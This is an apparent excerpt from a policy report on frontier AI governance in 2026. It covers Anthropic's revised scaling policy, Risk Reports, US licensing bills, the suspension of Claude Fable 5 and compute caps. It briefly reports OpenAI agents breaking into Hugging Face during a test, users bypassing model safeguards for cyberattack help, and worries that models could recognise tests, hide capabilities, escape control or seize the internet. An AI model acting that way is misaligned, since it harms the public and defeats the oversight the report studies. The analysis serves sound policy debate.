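Some invented numbers show how long such a zone could last. Suppose a regulator tolerates an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, credible estimates of any model's risk differ by a factor of 1,000, and each year's models are ten times as risky as the last. The zone begins when the highest estimate reaches 1 in 10,000. The lowest estimate is then 1 in 10 million and takes three years to reach the tolerance, by which time the highest is 1 in 10. Better evidence that narrowed the estimates to a factor of 100 would shorten the zone to two years.

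Full safeguards are due at the start of those three years if doubt about the danger is enough to require them, and at the end if proof is needed. The old policy required them at the start, which worked for ASL-3 because the safeguards were achievable. Applied to security against states, the same rule could have stopped Anthropic for years on evidence that few outsiders found convincing. Karnofsky thinks such a pause would have made the company look deluded and alarmist, and used up its credibility before it could prove anything.

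This is mainly a claim about politics, and it leaves the safety question open. People who want requirements first would answer that uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason to protect the public, and that a developer shouldn't be allowed to run the risk just because it can't yet prove how large it is. But the grey zone seriously weakens one hope behind the old design, that a company would stop at a threshold and governments would recognise the danger and act.

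### What happens if one company stops

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a company leading the race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down than one that has dropped out.

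This argument assumes that a careful company does more good by staying near the frontier than harm by advancing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants the industry to slow down.

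In November Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model to January after raising the safety and security standards it must meet before training begins. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the delay was at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By then Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Karnofsky feared the old policy had crowded out this kind of unglamorous work.

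Here the requirement changed the development plan, even though Anthropic had made no binding promise to pause. The episode suggests that a company can tolerate a short delay on its own, as does OpenAI's pause in the summer. It is weak evidence about a delay of years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might demand. But a fear of long pauses doesn't explain why Anthropic could not have promised short ones.

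### What Anthropic now promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. For each of four areas of risk, it lists Anthropic's own plan and what the company thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's own plans apply regardless of what rivals do, but the company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

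For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends. The gap is wider for novel chemical and biological weapons, which could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to bypass the safeguards or steal the model weights, which would probably require RAND's security level 4.

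The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for automated research. Anthropic thinks every developer at that threshold should make a strong argument that even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic itself promises security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and published findings, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

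Anthropic has also stopped specifying detailed safeguards for future levels. Developers would instead choose how to keep the risk low and have to argue that it is low. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap to keep up the pressure that Karnofsky valued in the old policy. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company publicly reports whether it has met them. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and may change them, but it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

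In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to at least match everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a test the system could have failed, but Anthropic carried out the assessment itself.

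Other goals were easier to complete. In April Anthropic marked the launch of "moonshot" security research (ambitious projects that may fail) as done because it had chosen two projects and begun work. It also completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from either of these how much safer the models became. In October the company added a goal about timing, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the framework as covering the speed of research alongside safeguards for particular models.

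The Roadmap resembles a development plan for safety work, with dates that outsiders can compare with the dates of new models. But missing a goal doesn't by itself delay a model. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to supply enough pressure. He admits this pressure is weaker than the threat of having to stop training, but hopes more realistic goals will make up for it.

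### Risk Reports

Anthropic also promises a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each one covers publicly available models and any internal models the company judges significantly riskier in certain ways than those it has already reported on. The report must describe the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and report any Roadmap goals it missed.

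Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out its case on misalignment in eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company then lists reasons the case might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as noted on ai.rud.is.

Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what other developers' systems already pose, is small. The report must then compare Anthropic with its rivals and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation, and the company's board must approve the decision. These requirements force the company to say openly that it is proceeding despite a high risk, but they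 don't prevent it from proceeding.

Outside review has already made a difference. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to judge it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request one but had not done so by August, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

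The interval between reports may also be too long. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year ago, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. At that rate, the models change about as much in the six months between reports as they previously did in a year.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

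Anthropic's old policy already had an exception for competition. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace its wording from a narrow emergency clause in 2023 to a broader one in the second version. OpenAI put a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Policy | What the developer must find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its own restrictions |
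| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, and will press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Clear evidence that no rival will soon match its highly capable model | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead ends |
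| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument | It will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding as written. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, admit publicly that it is lowering its requirement, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. That last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the strength of the policy depends heavily on how honestly OpenAI estimates the added risk.

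OpenAI and Anthropic now have opposite defaults. OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter requirement in force until the company can show that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic's current policy applies the stricter requirement only once the company has good evidence about its rivals. When that evidence is missing, the current policy therefore favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured caution.

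Anthropic's promises to delay also don't cover the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In such a race, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that everyone else is careful, so neither promise applies. This may be the normal situation if leading companies are usually a few months apart, as Amodei says. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could already do.

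### Promises that can be changed

Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit that hosts online discussion of AI safety, objects that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes. He argues that, in the end, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. He would have preferred Anthropic to describe the policy as an internal document, published for transparency, that the company could change whenever it liked.

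Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He replies that the policy was hard to change, since the rewrite took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. Such a slow process is an obstacle for a company that wants to drop a requirement the week before a launch, but it only delays a company that plans ahead. He also thinks it was better to announce the change early than to wait until a requirement was about to constrain the company, because waiting would have taught rivals that such promises disappear once they become inconvenient.

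Breaking that expectation does harm even if the new policy is better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that future agreements between companies and governments will be harder to reach. In a second post on the policy, he reads the new text as a plan of action that depends on trusting the company.

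Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were also negative at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view the change more favourably because they had doubted that the company would ever pause on its own, and they considered it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also noted that none of its existing safeguards had become weaker and that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

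Williams and Freund remain worried that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything comparable, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. Their suggestions show that Anthropic had options between a full promise to pause and no promise. It could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They think these commitments would have been a relatively small burden.

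### Learning more and settling for less

Karnofsky argues that developers should change requirements when they learn more about models, attacks and safeguards. He also argues that a developer may accept weaker requirements because its rivals have weak ones. These claims need different evidence, and Habryka draws the same distinction. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the company would revise its policy as it learned what worked, which he regards as drastically different from following the policy only if other companies did the same.

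One way to tell the claims apart is to ask whether the developer would still make the change if every rival were careful. Anthropic's switch from testing every three months to testing less often and more thoroughly meets this criterion. So does replacing a fixed list of controls with an argument about risk, if someone competent examines the argument. Such changes can also make a requirement stricter, as when Anthropic raised its standards in November.

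Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of state-proof security fails the test, because the company didn't discover that the security was unnecessary. It still recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for every developer whose models reach the relevant thresholds, but it is no longer willing to meet that standard alone.

That may still be the right decision if a solo pause would leave the most dangerous models in worse hands. But the evidence for that is information about competitors, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards or unreleased models they have. He gives this as a reason not to promise a pause that depends on what rivals do, but it is an equally good reason to doubt a company that relaxes its requirements because of its rivals.

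If competition is the obstacle, better knowledge about safeguards won't remove it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund think the company should be pushing harder for such rules by its own logic.

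## The case for licences and limits on development itself

A developer writes both its safety requirements and its development plan, and people who want public control think this matters more than whether it sets the requirements first or revises them as its models improve. A company that sets a requirement early can drop it before it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and one that revises its requirements in response to evidence also decides what the evidence means.

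In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to US Senate leaders together with organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI 2026). They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and to require independent audits of advanced models. Some developers agree in part. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines and called for binding rules that go beyond requiring companies to publish information.

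A government could require a licence for each model or training run, which officials would examine and then approve or reject. It could also limit all developers' plans without examining any particular model, for example by capping training compute. Licensing requires officials who can judge difficult evidence, while a cap mostly requires them to count chips and hours. However, a cap stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

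### Applying for a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, was an influential early case for public oversight, and its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have access to a model, and that models spread through theft, leaks and open release. It proposed safety standards, a register to show the government what developers were building, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one enforcement option, suitable only for the riskiest activities.

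The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes close to requiring a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or face steep daily fines.

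Any such scheme must define who has to apply. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that Anderljung and colleagues had also mentioned as a possible test. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, used the same figure but covered only models accessible to users in the United States. A developer that kept a model to itself might have argued that the bill did not apply.

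Most licensing proposals, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, focus on release because that is when the public first gets access to the model. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent it. Anderljung and colleagues saw a case for licensing development as well, because thieves can steal a model before its release.

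Requiring a licence before training can be costly if hardware sits idle during the review. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the eight buildings planned at Abilene will hold about $21 billion of computing hardware. If that hardware lost its value evenly over four years, leaving it idle for a 30-day review would waste roughly $440 million. The developer could reduce that loss by running other work during the review or by applying before construction finished. Applying early would bring the safety decision closer to the decision about compute, but the model wouldn't exist yet, so officials would be judging a forecast and planned safeguards.

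The applicant next has to supply evidence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the results, and monitor the model afterwards. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the department demand code, training data, model weights and architecture details. Developers would have to take part in the programme before release, which is a weaker requirement than passing a test. A full licence needs a pass mark, and choosing one again means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

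American proposals differ on which agency should decide. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, which has long experience with nuclear weapons. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Other proposals would give the decision to the Department of Commerce, whose usual work includes promoting American business.

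Finally, the law has to specify what happens if the authority runs out of time. A company can't start a nuclear reactor merely because the regulator is late. In US merger control, companies can usually complete their deal after a 30-day waiting period unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. Under the nuclear rule, an understaffed AI licensing office could halt the industry without ever finding a danger, while under the merger rule it would let dangerous models through. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the consultant Michelle De Mooy recommends something close to the merger rule, with a maximum review period followed by automatic release unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

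### Executive Order 14409

Current US policy rejects licensing, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it.

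That access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners, whom the government may help choose. The order doesn't specify what officials should do if they find something alarming near the end of that period. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, whereas IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* calls it voluntary. Trump abandoned that draft on 21 May, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI.

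De Mooy finds the result hard to assess from outside. The White House said it would keep the framework secret, and companies could not tell when the time limit began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it expired. OpenAI held back general access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks while a limited group of organisations used it. By August, about 100 organisations had been approved for early access under unpublished criteria. De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review. They can't do that when the threshold is classified, so the order gives companies little reason to change their development plans early.

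### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration took a leading model, Claude Fable 5, off the market. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards for public use. Within days of its release, there were reports that users could bypass the safeguards and get help with cyberattacks.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. An article on the legal site Mondaq says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no means of separating foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back into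 Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

Commerce relied on export control law, which the government had until then used mainly for chips and computing hardware. Commerce had in effect imposed a licence, because Anthropic needed official approval before foreigners could use its models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented and reported doubts about its validity. The June order had not removed the power, because it ruled out licensing only under its own section on frontier models and elsewhere left agencies' existing legal authority untouched.

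A bipartisan group of House members asked why the government had acted and whether other companies should expect the same. Nearly a week after the suspension, officials had given no public explanation, as Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post*. The silence was more troubling because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government over limits on military use of its models. Outsiders could not check whether the danger justified the order or whether a company on better terms with the administration would have received one.

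The episode shows that the American government can stop a model very quickly without a licensing law, but not that it can do it well. The order came after release, disrupted customers who had built services on the model, and had no evident effect on how Anthropic trained its next one.

### Suspension by Commerce or by a court

Two proposals would replace this kind of improvisation with a defined power to stop a model. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with colleagues from both parties. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threatened harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion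 in property damage. The bill doesn't require permission before training or release.

In an emergency the Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, before making the full finding. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. If both sides used all their time, officials would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only after a new finding based on the latest facts. If Commerce missed its deadline, the developer could resume the activity, and officials couldn't issue another provisional order for it unless the facts had materially changed.

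If the government delays, a developer can go ahead under the FRONTIER Act but must wait under a strict licence. This matters most in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show that a risk is low or prove that it is high. A licensing authority could refuse a model in that zone because the developer hadn't shown that the risk was low, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the developer go ahead because the Secretary hadn't proved that it was high. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, but the government could act only on much larger risks.

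The bill would also make this power the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. This would probably have prevented the Fable 5 order if the administration had given catastrophe as its reason. An official who cited another national security concern might still argue that export law applied.

Anthropic's proposal gives a court the final decision on suspending a model. Politico reported in October that the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note of 5 November, described the draft as still private, so its terms are known from press reports. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent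 risk. No other part of the government could suspend it. The harm thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce.

The draft is based on the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework is more tentative than the draft and lists powers and protections that legislators could combine. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One protection would require the agency to go to court for each of these actions. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It could then intervene only if a developer had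 skipped a required step, an evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's assessment or an evaluator had found a significant danger. For emergencies, the framework suggests temporary measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in a post on X reported by CNA. One visible difference is that the House bill would let Commerce issue an order itself. The reported grounds for suspension are also narrower than the framework's areas of risk, which include automated AI research as a fourth. A model that sped up its developer's research to a dangerous degree would not qualify for suspension until it threatened one of the other three harms.

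| Arrangement | When the government can act | Who can stop a model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Before release | The law bars release until the developer complies with the testing programme | The developer needs to have complied before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | The developer may release |
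| FRONTIER Act | During development, internal use or release, once catastrophe is imminent | The Secretary of Commerce | Development continues, and provisional orders lapse |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Once one of three kinds of catastrophe is imminent | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Development continues |

Only the requirement in the first row comes before release in every case it covers. None of the four requires a developer to get permission before buying chips or starting pretraining.

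### Limits on compute and pace

A compute cap applies earlier, to the development plan itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and another on how fast a finished model may run.

An inspector can check compliance with a cap on training compute using fairly simple arithmetic. Suppose, in round numbers, that a cluster has 50,000 chips and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they perform 5 × 10^19 a second, so a training run on the whole cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days and 10^27 in about 231. An inspector who knows the size of a cluster and how long it has been training can calculate the most compute the run could have used. The developer can do the same calculation before ordering the chips, and has no reason to build a cluster for runs it can't legally carry out.

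The same simplicity is a weakness, because a cap limits compute, not the capability that creates the danger. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run at the same cap could do what once took eight times as much compute. The government would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent capability from rising. A cap on growth would be less restrictive. If the largest run could only double each year instead of quadrupling, it would be eight times as large after three years instead of 64 times.

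Legislators could also ban a development method. According to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action to deal with "urgent matter"*, Senator Chris Van Hollen said in autumn 2026 that Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Such a ban would address the worry about losing control more directly than a compute cap. It would also be harder to define, since models already write code for their developers and legislators would have to decide how much help is too much.

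Calls for slower AI development gained support in 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CNA, he worried that AI agents working together might be able to seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. The news agency ANI lists three steps from the essay: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first, because no company can carry out the other two alone.

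Amodei's essay proposes a direction rather than a definite cap, and leaves governments and companies to agree on the amount. Reaching that agreement is the difficult part, because competitors that privately settle on a slower schedule may break competition law, and each would want proof that the others were keeping to it.

There were some results by early December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and in November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January. The signatories of September's White House Accord accepted only voluntary measures. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that it remained unclear how much government oversight the companies would accept. The United States still had no binding common limit on compute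 or the pace of development.

Congress had talked a good deal but passed nothing. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The talks also covered a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They have promised early action, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

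### Can officials see the danger coming?

Every proposal for prior permission depends on somebody being able to recognise dangerous development before it happens. Data centre construction is easy to see, as Epoch AI's tracking of Abilene shows, and a government could demand far better information than satellite images. But regulators can tell little from the size of a cluster about what a model trained there will do, and OpenAI measured Astra's skill at cyberattacks only weeks before release.

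De Mooy adds that developers can keep a training run just below a compute limit, or change a model's abilities afterwards with training that uses little compute. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by adding the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, but a small amount of extra training can have a large effect while barely raising that total. A licence before pretraining would therefore work best as a check on things that officials can see at that stage, such as security, isolation and the plan for testing. They would need to do another review before the model is used internally and before it is released.

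### Are there few enough developers to license?

For now, the cost of frontier models keeps the number of developers small, and the proposed bills rely on this. To count as a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company and its affiliates must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that only these companies would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Smaller developers would need at most an audit of whether they follow their own framework.

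The requirement for both revenue and spending leaves a gap. A company with investors but no product could spend $10 billion on a dangerous model and avoid the closest scrutiny, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Anthropic's framework would cover such a company, because it applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either high revenue or high spending.

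The assumption is likely to weaken over time. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that capability thresholds may eventually have to replace cost thresholds. If many more organisations can train such models, officials will have more applicants to examine and be more likely to miss one. Openly released weights make this worse, since a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Licensing could give people time to develop better defences against biological and cyber attacks, but it would be unwise to rely on it permanently.

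### Can an authority judge the evidence in time?

The government would need expert staff, access to the models and agreed methods before any deadline started to run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, found that the blueprint lists duties that actually form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Requirements for evaluations mean little until evaluators can carry them out. Governments may therefore get the order wrong too, by passing a licensing law before they have built the office to grant the licences.

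The main US body for testing models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). LawAI reports that an earlier House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for it, about a third of one per cent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the eight buildings at Abilene. De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. A critic of the later bill made the point about capacity in the title of an online post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

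Thirty days is also rather short. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity after first saying that it might have, and its staff already knew the model. A government could shorten its review by working alongside the developer throughout training. Officials could then have most of the evidence before the final decision, which would make a 30-day limit more reasonable. The June order permits developers to consult the government about models still under development but doesn't require them to.

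Judging a model also means deciding how much risk to accept. The FRONTIER Act says safeguards are good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one. It also leaves officials to compare faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic, and even an authority with excellent engineers could get stuck on that comparison.

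### What if rivals abroad carry on?

American law can reach a foreign developer that wants American customers, but it can't easily control a training run in another country. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that strict rules would give China the lead. How much a rule helps foreign rivals depends on whether it adds a delay or slows the pace of development.

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a foreign one and both are advancing at the same rate. A review that delays each release by one month, while research continues, cuts the lead to five months and leaves it there. A cap that halves the American rate of progress closes the gap in a year. This example is simplified, because a rival that learns by copying the leader's published models would slow down too. Still, it suggests that a country acting alone could require reviews with firm deadlines and keep most of its lead.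 A lasting limit on pace would eventually need agreement abroad, or strong evidence that rivals couldn't catch up.

Export controls help somewhat if they keep advanced chips away from rivals. The Fable 5 order, by contrast, kept foreigners from using an American model but did nothing to slow models built elsewhere. Even under an agreement with China, each government would need to verify how the other was using its data centres. That is easier for a cap on large training runs than for a ban on AI-assisted research.

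### Objections to a licensing body

Dean Ball, an analyst who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has persistently criticised licensing. He doubts that officials could write a workable standard for a technology with so many uses. He also expects people with other aims to try to influence who is refused permission. A profession that feared replacement by AI would have good reason to lobby against new models, and an established company might welcome rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford. Ball also considers government control of the most capable models dangerous in itself.

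Ball would start with transparency, and has drafted a statute that would require it of only the largest developers. In it, he warns that a patchwork of state rules on how companies design, train and release models would slow innovation and hurt start-ups in particular. Under the statute, states would keep their power over how people use AI and over general matters such as contract and criminal law.

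The Fable 5 suspension lends some support to Ball's worry about power. Officials used a broad security law against a company the government was in dispute with, and didn't explain themselves. Supporters of licensing can reply that this happened without a licensing law, and that a good one would have required reasons, a hearing and a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would put the burden of proof on Commerce at the hearing and let the developer challenge a final order in court. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

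These protections address the objection about arbitrary power better than the one about officials' ignorance. A judge can tell whether officials followed the procedure, but may be no better than they are at estimating what a model could do. Each extra hearing also keeps a dangerous model in use for longer, unless the law suspends it while the case continues. Transparency alone, Ball's starting point, would let the public learn of a danger without giving anyone the power to stop it.

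The Trump administration's objection is mainly economic and strategic. The June order says the United States leads in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to the Associated Press, and he has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies.

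The government's own conduct weakens this position. An unpublished review and a shutdown at 90 minutes' notice are also burdensome, and they are harder to plan for than a rule with a known threshold. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she objects that the government has kept its discretion without adopting a process. A company planning a data centre could allow for a 30-day review if it knew about it two years in advance.

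Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company's decision to wait is useful evidence that it can bear the delay. But protecting people from a catastrophe also depends on companies that decide not to wait, and Meta's delay doesn't oblige them to.

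## Whether thresholds can be fixed in advance

Legislators who want to bind developers reluctant to wait must decide which models and companies a law covers before anyone can test those models. The EU and three American states have set their thresholds as an amount of training compute, while companies' own policies mostly use capability thresholds. Both kinds of threshold go out of date, for different reasons.

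### The thresholds legislators have chosen

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's resulting duties: notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can start before training begins.

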